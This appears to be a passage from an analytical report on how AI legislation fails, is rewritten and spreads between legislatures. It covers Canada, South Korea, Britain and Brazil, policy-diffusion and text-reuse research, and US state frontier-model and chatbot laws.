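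By 2024 the committee was voting on C-27 clause by clause, but the work stalled over the privacy provisions. That autumn, a dispute over government documents began blocking most business in the House of Commons. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and obtained a prorogation, which ended the parliamentary session and its unfinished government bills, including C-27. The Commons could have revived the bill in the next session of the same Parliament, but an election in April brought in a new Parliament.

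The bill died when Parliament was prorogued, having failed to pass after two and a half years of slow progress. The new government chose not to revive it. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the government would not bring back the old act wholesale and would put more emphasis on the economic benefits of AI.

### South Korea: lapse, merger and a law

South Korea's National Assembly serves a fixed four-year term, and unfinished bills lapse when it ends. In February 2023 a subcommittee merged several AI bills into one that included the principle that companies could release AI products first and face regulation afterward. Civic groups and the country's human rights commission objected. The bill had not advanced further when the term ended in May 2024.

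Members of the next Assembly filed a new set of bills, and the science committee merged 19 of them. The Assembly passed the result on December 26, 2024. The law dropped the "release first" principle and left out the outright bans on certain uses of AI that some of the bills had proposed, but it kept the support for industry common to most drafts. It requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of high-impact systems and take safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The maximum fine is 30 million won, only about $20,000.

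The law took effect on January 22, 2026, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. It requires more of companies than the 2023 text did, but its penalties would have little effect on a large one.

South Korea and Canada were both in a political crisis while their AI bills were pending. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, and Korea's National Assembly impeached him on December 14 and passed the AI law twelve days later. Trudeau announced his resignation eleven days after that. Korea's Assembly controlled its own calendar and could carry on without the president, whereas Canada's prime minister could have the session ended. The comparison is imperfect because the Korean bill had cleared its committee the month before it passed, and Canada's had not cleared committee.

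### Britain: a bill without government time

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 as a private member's bill, one proposed by an individual legislator rather than the government. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators. It would also have required businesses using AI to appoint a responsible officer and to let accredited outside auditors examine their systems.

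The House of Lords passed Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in May 2024, but the general election called that month ended the Parliament before the House of Commons could consider it. Holmes reintroduced nearly the same text in March 2025. By the end of that year it had not had its second reading, the first main debate on a bill.

Holmes had little reason to weaken the text, because no one was negotiating over it. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and normally leaves only 13 Fridays in a session for private members' bills. A bill from the Lords needs time from the government or a place on one of those Fridays, when bills from members of the Commons come first. Ministers could stop the proposal by giving it no time, without having to defeat it.

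In July 2024 the Labour government announced that it would seek its own legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. A private member's bill that is repeatedly reintroduced can embarrass a government over such a promise, even when the bill has almost no chance of becoming law.

### Brazil: passed by one chamber, waiting in the other

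Brazil's bill 2338/2023 is a replacement for a short bill that the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed in 2021. The earlier bill consisted mainly of principles. The Senate asked a commission of legal experts for a fuller one, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced their draft in May 2023. It classified AI systems by risk and gave people the right to get an explanation, contest a decision and have a human review it.

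Brazil's Senate approved an amended version of the AI bill on December 10, 2024. Senators removed social media recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems after opposition members argued that regulating them could lead to censorship. They also dropped a special rule, proposed by experts, that made operators of high-risk systems liable without proof of fault, and relied on existing liability law instead. They kept the rights for individuals, payment to copyright holders for training data, and fines of up to 50 million reais, or 2% of revenue.

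The Chamber set up a special committee in 2025 and then postponed its vote until 2026. Unlike most of the bills here, this one does not expire at the end of the legislature, because the Chamber's rules carry over bills that come from the Senate. This protects it from lapsing as Canada's bill did, but it also means the Chamber does not have to reach a decision.

### Whether parliamentary systems fail differently

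In this group, only Canada and Britain have parliamentary systems, in which the government depends on the legislature's support and largely sets the legislature's agenda. South Korea and Brazil have separately elected presidents, and their legislatures work more like Congress or a US state legislature, with many members filing rival bills and committees merging them.

In a US state, a bill usually has to compete with hundreds of others for a hearing, and then may face a veto from a governor who is not part of the legislature. In Britain, ministers settle a bill's fate earlier, when they decide whether to introduce it or, if it is someone else's, give it parliamentary time, so a prime minister doesn't need a veto. Ministers also tend to negotiate government bills before publishing them, so a failed bill often leaves no text to compare with its successor. Failed AI legislation is therefore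 easy to undercount in parliamentary countries.

That control is limited when the governing party lacks a majority, as Trudeau's did in Canada. His government could introduce C-27 but could not hurry it through committee, and opponents could delay it much as they do in a state legislature. Critics also complained that the bill's scope was vague, as critics did in Colorado. But C-27 failed in a distinctively parliamentary way, when Trudeau's resignation ended the session.

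The comparison suggests that legislators abroad narrow AI bills for much the same reason as those in US states, to win over people whose votes they need. However, four countries are too few to establish a rule, and their bills differed in ambition. Brazil's senators dropped the rule on social media to pass their bill. Holmes, like the sponsors of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, could keep his text intact because nobody was offering votes in exchange for changes.

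## How provisions spread between legislatures

Most state bills on frontier models use the same threshold, 10^26 computing operations, which CSIS traces to a 2023 executive order by President Biden. California's AB 1018 took much of its final wording from a Colorado law that was three months old. Political scientists study this kind of borrowing as policy diffusion, the process by which one government's choices affect those of others.

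Similar laws don't prove diffusion, because two states may ban the same practice after the same scandal without either looking at the other's law. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion from convergence, in which states' policies become more alike for any reason. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke, 2026) sets a strict test for diffusion, requiring that one government's decision measurably raise or lower the odds that another will act. Of the 79 articles it reviewed from a journal on state politics, 30 measured no such influence.

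### From leading states to learning from failure

Early research on how policies spread examined which states adopt them first. In 1969, Jack Walker scored the states on how early they had adopted each of 88 policies, relative to the first and last adopters, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Which states are most innovative* (2012). If the first state adopts a policy in 2000 and the last in 2020, a state that adopts it in 2005 is a quarter of the way along the scale. Early adopters tended to be larger and wealthier, and Walker argued that policies spread between neighbors. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) later updated the scores. Walker's approach can predict where the next version of a policy will appear, but not what it will contain, because the scores don't reflect differences between versions.

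A state may adopt the same policy as its neighbors because they influenced it or because it has similar problems. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry 1990) uses event history analysis to separate these explanations. This method treats each year in which a state could still adopt a policy as a separate observation and estimates the chance that the state adopts it that year. The study had about 900 observations, and states adopted a lottery in only 3% of them.

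States were more likely to adopt a lottery if their neighbors had one, but the size of the effect depended on the state's finances and the timing of its elections. In an election year, a state with poor finances had a predicted 2% chance of adopting a lottery if no neighbor had one, and a 30% chance if six neighbors did. In the year after an election, with average finances, having six neighbors with lotteries raised the predicted chance only from 0.1% to 6.5%. This suggests that a failed AI bill should do better on its return if nearby states have passed something similar, but mainly if legislators already have their own reasons to act.

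In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tested four explanations for why policies spread between governments, using antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. A government learns when it judges whether a policy worked elsewhere. It competes when it considers whether it will gain or lose business because of its neighbors' rules. It imitates when it copies another government in order to resemble it, and it is coerced when a higher government restricts or penalizes its choices. In their example of the difference between learning and imitation, a child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone get hurt has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

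The study found evidence of all four. A city's odds of adopting a law rose by 49% for each additional 10% of the state's population already living under a similar one. The odds tripled if the nearest larger city had such a law, and fell by 14% if three nearby cities of equal size lacked one. A state law forbidding stronger local rules cut the odds by 94%.

These figures come from testing each mechanism separately. When all four were in the same model, the nearest larger city's effect fell from tripling the odds to raising them by about 60%, because some of what had looked like imitation was learning. The effect of state preemption barely changed. The effect of imitation also faded faster than the others, and large cities imitated less than small ones.

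The four mechanisms imply different changes to a bill's text as it spreads:

| Mechanism | What it predicts for later versions |
|---|---|
| Learning | They keep provisions that worked elsewhere and drop those that failed |
| Competition | They are weaker if companies could leave, or match other states' rules if uniformity helps business |
| Imitation | They follow a prominent state's text closely, including parts that do not suit the new state |
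| Coercion | They avoid whatever a higher government penalizes |

Studies of adoption usually record only whether a state has a policy. "Innovation and Reinvention in State Policymaking" (1991), by Henry Glick and Scott Hays, examined the contents of living will laws, which let people refuse, in advance, treatment that would only prolong dying. Glick and Hays found that states rewrote the laws as the idea spread, which researchers call reinvention. Later versions of a policy should therefore differ from the first even when states did borrow it.

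States can also learn what to avoid. Volden (2016), in *Failures*, compared pairs of states that had the same welfare-to-work policy between 1997 and 2002. If the policy failed in one state, for example by not getting welfare recipients into jobs, the other was much more likely to abandon it. This happened more often when the two states were ideologically similar and when the second state had a more professional legislature, with longer sessions and more staff. In the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures*, Volden goes further, saying that only highly professional legislatures learn this way.

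Few AI laws have failed in this way so far. Colorado repealed its 2024 law before it took effect, so nobody found out whether it would have reduced discrimination. Other states could observe only a political failure, in which the law's supporters defended it for two years and lost. Legislators do seem to respond to political failures. According to CSIS, none of the later frontier bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires the ability to shut a model down, which was one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047. But legislators don't always drop a provision that failed elsewhere. Requirements for outside audits failed in California and New York, and Illinois then adopted one.

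### How researchers detect copied text

Shared wording is one way to tell borrowing from coincidence. Two drafters working independently may both require companies to report accidents, but they will seldom write the same 20 words in a row.

Take two invented provisions:

- A: "A large developer shall report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours."
- B: "Each developer shall report any critical safety incident to the attorney general within 15 days."

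The simplest method splits each sentence into overlapping sequences of, for example, three words. Each provision has 15 words and therefore 13 sequences. The first two in A are "a large developer" and "large developer shall". The two provisions contain 19 different sequences in total, and 7 appear in both, so the overlap is 37%.

That seems low for two such similar sentences. Part of the reason is that the extra word "critical" in B breaks up every sequence that crosses it. Local alignment, a method from genetics, handles such gaps better. It searches for the best-matching stretch of the two texts, adding points for words that match and subtracting points for words that differ or are missing. Suppose a match adds 2 points and a mismatch or gap subtracts 1.

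| Provision A | Provision B | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A large | Each | Outside the stretch |
| developer shall report any | developer shall report any | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| (nothing) | critical | −1 |
| safety incident to the attorney general within | safety incident to the attorney general within | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| 72 hours | 15 days | Outside the stretch |

The total is 21. Two identical 15-word sentences would score 30, so the provisions reach 70% of the maximum. The method leaves out both ends because including them would lower the score.

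The ends of the two provisions, however, contain much of what a company would care about. Provision A covers only large developers and gives them 72 hours to report, while B covers every developer, allows 15 days, and requires reports only of critical incidents. A high score is good evidence that one drafter saw the other's text, or that both worked from a third text, but it doesn't measure which provision is stricter. The method also misses borrowing when a drafter keeps the idea and rewrites the sentence.

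### What the text-reuse studies found

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, applied local alignment to Congress. They divided 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills from 2009 and 2010 into about 120,000 sections. There were 7.2 billion possible pairs of sections, so they first discarded pairs with little in common, which left about 1.6 million. An alignment had to start from a run of ten identical words. The longest run shared by the invented provisions above is seven words, so this search would have missed them.

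The study focused on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law. The bill that became the act began as a short proposal on mortgage help for service members, much as Illinois's SB 315 began as a change to a lending law. The final text was more than 900 pages long and included many provisions from failed bills, some by Republicans. One provision, which requires large employers to give nursing mothers break time, is worded very similarly to a section of a Senate bill that never left committee. The matching text covers 59% of one section and 55% of the other.

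Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, studied about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. They thought the ten-word rule was too strict for comparing 50 legislatures with different drafting habits. For each bill, they used a search engine to find the 500 most similar bills, then aligned its text with theirs, counting only pairs from different states.

Linder and colleagues checked their text-similarity scores against other evidence. Bills from ideologically similar sponsors shared more text, as did bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had listed as covering the same policy. States that tended to follow each other's policies also shared more text. Linder and colleagues also found that Republican legislators' bills resembled those of Republicans in other states more than Democrats' bills resembled those of other Democrats. Model bills from conservative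 groups may be part of the reason, but similar wording alone does not show who wrote it first.

Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray found in "Copy and Paste Lawmaking" (2019) that legislatures with fewer resources borrowed more text from other states. This fits the earlier finding that legislators with less staff and time relied more on business-backed drafts. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* describes a larger dataset for studying such drafts, which pairs nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group with state bills from 1995 to 2013.

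The large text comparisons end by 2015, when states had hardly any AI laws. AB 1018 suggests that the pattern may not hold for AI, because the drafters who copied Colorado's wording work for one of the best-staffed legislatures in the country. They had only ten days before the deadline, so lack of time may matter even in legislatures with plenty of staff.

### Which states pass AI laws

Studies of how states adopt AI laws are few and recent. Srinivas Parinandi and colleagues found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI (cited in Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, *Regulating AI*, 2026). A committee can help legislators learn about other states' laws and draft their own. But legislators who already want to regulate AI are more likely to create a committee, so the committee may be an early sign of a law rather than its cause.

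Migineishvili and colleagues identified AI committees in 31 states and analyzed reports from the 18 that had published any. The reports focused more on AI's benefits than on its risks, which they often discussed briefly and vaguely. If committees do lead to consumer protection laws, they may do so by giving interested members staff and a reason to keep working on the subject, and probably not by alarming legislators.

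The Brookings study of pass rates compared states' wealth, politics and workforce but didn't include whether their neighbors had acted, so it can't show whether states influenced each other.

Timing makes influence hard to measure. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, observe that many studies capture a policy at one moment in its spread. The factors that explain the first few adoptions may not explain later ones. Only three states have a general frontier-model law, which is too few for the method Berry and Berry used on lotteries.

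### Lawmakers who share drafts

Bills on automated decisions spread partly through the multistate working group that James Maroney of Connecticut and Robert Rodriguez of Colorado helped lead. Similar bills appeared in Texas and Virginia within about a year of Colorado's 2024 law.

Only Colorado enacted a bill close to Maroney's template, and it later replaced that law. Legislators in the network could quickly introduce the same idea in several states, but each bill still needed enough votes and a governor's signature. By mid-2026 Babwah Brennen described a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination. Legislators who share drafts presumably also tell each other which ones cause trouble, so the network may have sped up the retreat from these provisions as well as their spread.

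Interest groups also write templates. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose model bills on other subjects many states have used, finished a model AI act in August 2024. The act creates a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can apply for an agreement that reduces its regulatory burden for a limited time and number of users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says several state efforts appear to reflect ALEC's model and notes that Utah and Texas have sandboxes.

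Utah's legislature created its AI sandbox program in March 2024, five months before the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) finished its model sandbox bill. Utah's statute already used the term "regulatory mitigation agreement", which also appears in ALEC's text, so ALEC probably borrowed from Utah. Texas passed its sandbox in 2025 and could have taken the idea from either. Because a model bill can spread a provision to other states without having originated it, a text comparison that ignored the dates would overstate ALEC's role.

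### Why the frontier laws look alike

CSIS compared six state bills with the European Union's code of practice, international commitments made by companies, and a proposal from Anthropic. All of them call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. CSIS thinks it unlikely that the states copied Europe, because the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including violations of fundamental rights, and the states did not adopt those parts.

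CSIS attributes this to the same people and organizations working on all of these documents at about the same time. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after its veto, began chairing a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another of the code's working groups and coauthored the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned. The few companies that build such models took part on both sides of the Atlantic, as did many advocacy groups, some of which had the same funders.

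This is a common cause, so resemblance alone is weak evidence that one government influenced another. The evidence is better for particular provisions. New York's chapter amendment adopted California's definitions outright, and Illinois modeled its act on both states' laws. In 2026 Connecticut adopted only the protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, leaving out the risk assessments, incident reports and audits. Babwah Brennen attributes this to the New York and California model, but New York's law has no whistleblower section, so the precedent must be California's.

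New York can't have based its choice on the results of California's law, because Hochul and the legislators agreed on the amendment in December 2025, before that law had taken effect. They could see only that it had survived industry opposition and a governor's review. Legislators can even learn from provisions that another state has dropped, as when a California committee cited New York's audit requirement after New York had removed it.

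Competition probably explains more. For the frontier laws, the stronger economic pressure was toward uniformity, which lets a company use one safety framework in every state. Governors do worry about driving away investment, as Youngkin did in Virginia. But while smokers can drive to a restaurant in the next city, an AI developer can't avoid New York's law by moving its offices to Texas if it still offers its models in New York. Shipan and Volden's competition hypothesis allows for pressure toward uniformity, because matching a neighbor's rules can also bring benefits. It would explain why New York accepted most of California's text and why companies that had opposed stricter bills could support this one.

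Drafters started from a shared text and changed the parts their own legislators cared about, much as states did with living will laws. Illinois added audits that companies had fought elsewhere, and New York kept its 72-hour deadline.

### Chatbot laws in fourteen states

Companion chatbot laws spread faster. According to Babwah Brennen, 14 states followed California and New York in the first half of 2026, mostly by building on those two states' laws; eight were under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control.

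The provisions spread so quickly that legislators are unlikely to have learned from their results, since the first laws had been in force for only a few months. Simple imitation is not a much more convincing explanation, because Republican legislators seldom want to resemble California and they changed what they borrowed. Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight. The basic requirements, such as a warning that the chatbot is not human, were easy to reuse because they were short and had already passed two legislatures.

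The deaths and lawsuits that alarmed California legislators also made news elsewhere, so many states would probably have acted on chatbots without the two early laws. Those laws may have influenced the content of other states' bills more than whether those states acted. This fits Berry and Berry's findings on lotteries, because a neighbor's example had the most effect where politicians already had a motive. Most states also elected governors in 2026, and politicians like to pass popular measures, such as laws to protect children, in an election year.

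### Whether federal threats changed state laws

Babwah Brennen's analysis is the most direct attempt so far to see whether the threats of lawsuits and lost broadband money in President Trump's December 2025 order changed what states did. The main evidence that they did is that the number of states enacting AI laws fell from 39 in the first half of 2025 to 29 in the first half of 2026.

Legislators also moved toward child safety, data centers and consumer protection. The order had listed child safety and data center infrastructure among the subjects that a federal law should leave to states. Babwah Brennen suggests that these exemptions softened the order's chilling effect by showing legislators which laws were safe to pass. Coercion would produce this pattern, but each part of it has other explanations.

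The number of states dropped partly because of legislative calendars. Texas, Montana and North Dakota, which account for three of the ten missing states, passed AI laws in 2025 but had no regular session in 2026.

The shift in topics also had other causes. Families were suing chatbot companies before the order, and many residents were angry about the effect of data centers on electricity bills. Oklahoma, for example, now requires utilities to charge large data centers for the cost of serving them. States passed 28 data center laws in the first half of 2026, only one more than in the same period of 2025, but legislators who had mostly offered tax breaks began to impose conditions. Broad bills on algorithmic discrimination were already failing before Trump took office. The share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties barely changed, from 32% in 2025 to 31% in 2026.

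If the threat to broadband funding worked, states with more money at stake should have passed fewer AI laws. The initial figures were consistent with this. The average allocation was $742 million for states that had enacted an AI law by July and $921 million for those that had not. Babwah Brennen expected the gap to narrow once California enacted a law, which it did in September. The article assigns the two revised averages to the wrong groups. Counting California's $1.86 billion among the states with laws gives averages of about $780 million for that group and $874 million for the other.

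Most of the remaining gap comes from Texas, which had no regular session and whose allocation of about $3.3 billion is the largest. Without Texas, the average for states that had not acted falls to about $745 million, slightly below the average for states that had. On these figures, the funding threat had no visible effect on which states passed AI laws.

The order could still have affected what the laws contain. A count of enacted laws would not show that a legislator dropped a provision after reading the order. Shipan and Volden could measure coercion by comparing cities in states that had overridden local smoking rules with cities in states that had not. There is no similar comparison group here, because the order reached every state on the same day. A better test would compare successive drafts of bills on exempt and non-exempt topics before and after December 2025, along with any reasons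 sponsors gave for their changes.
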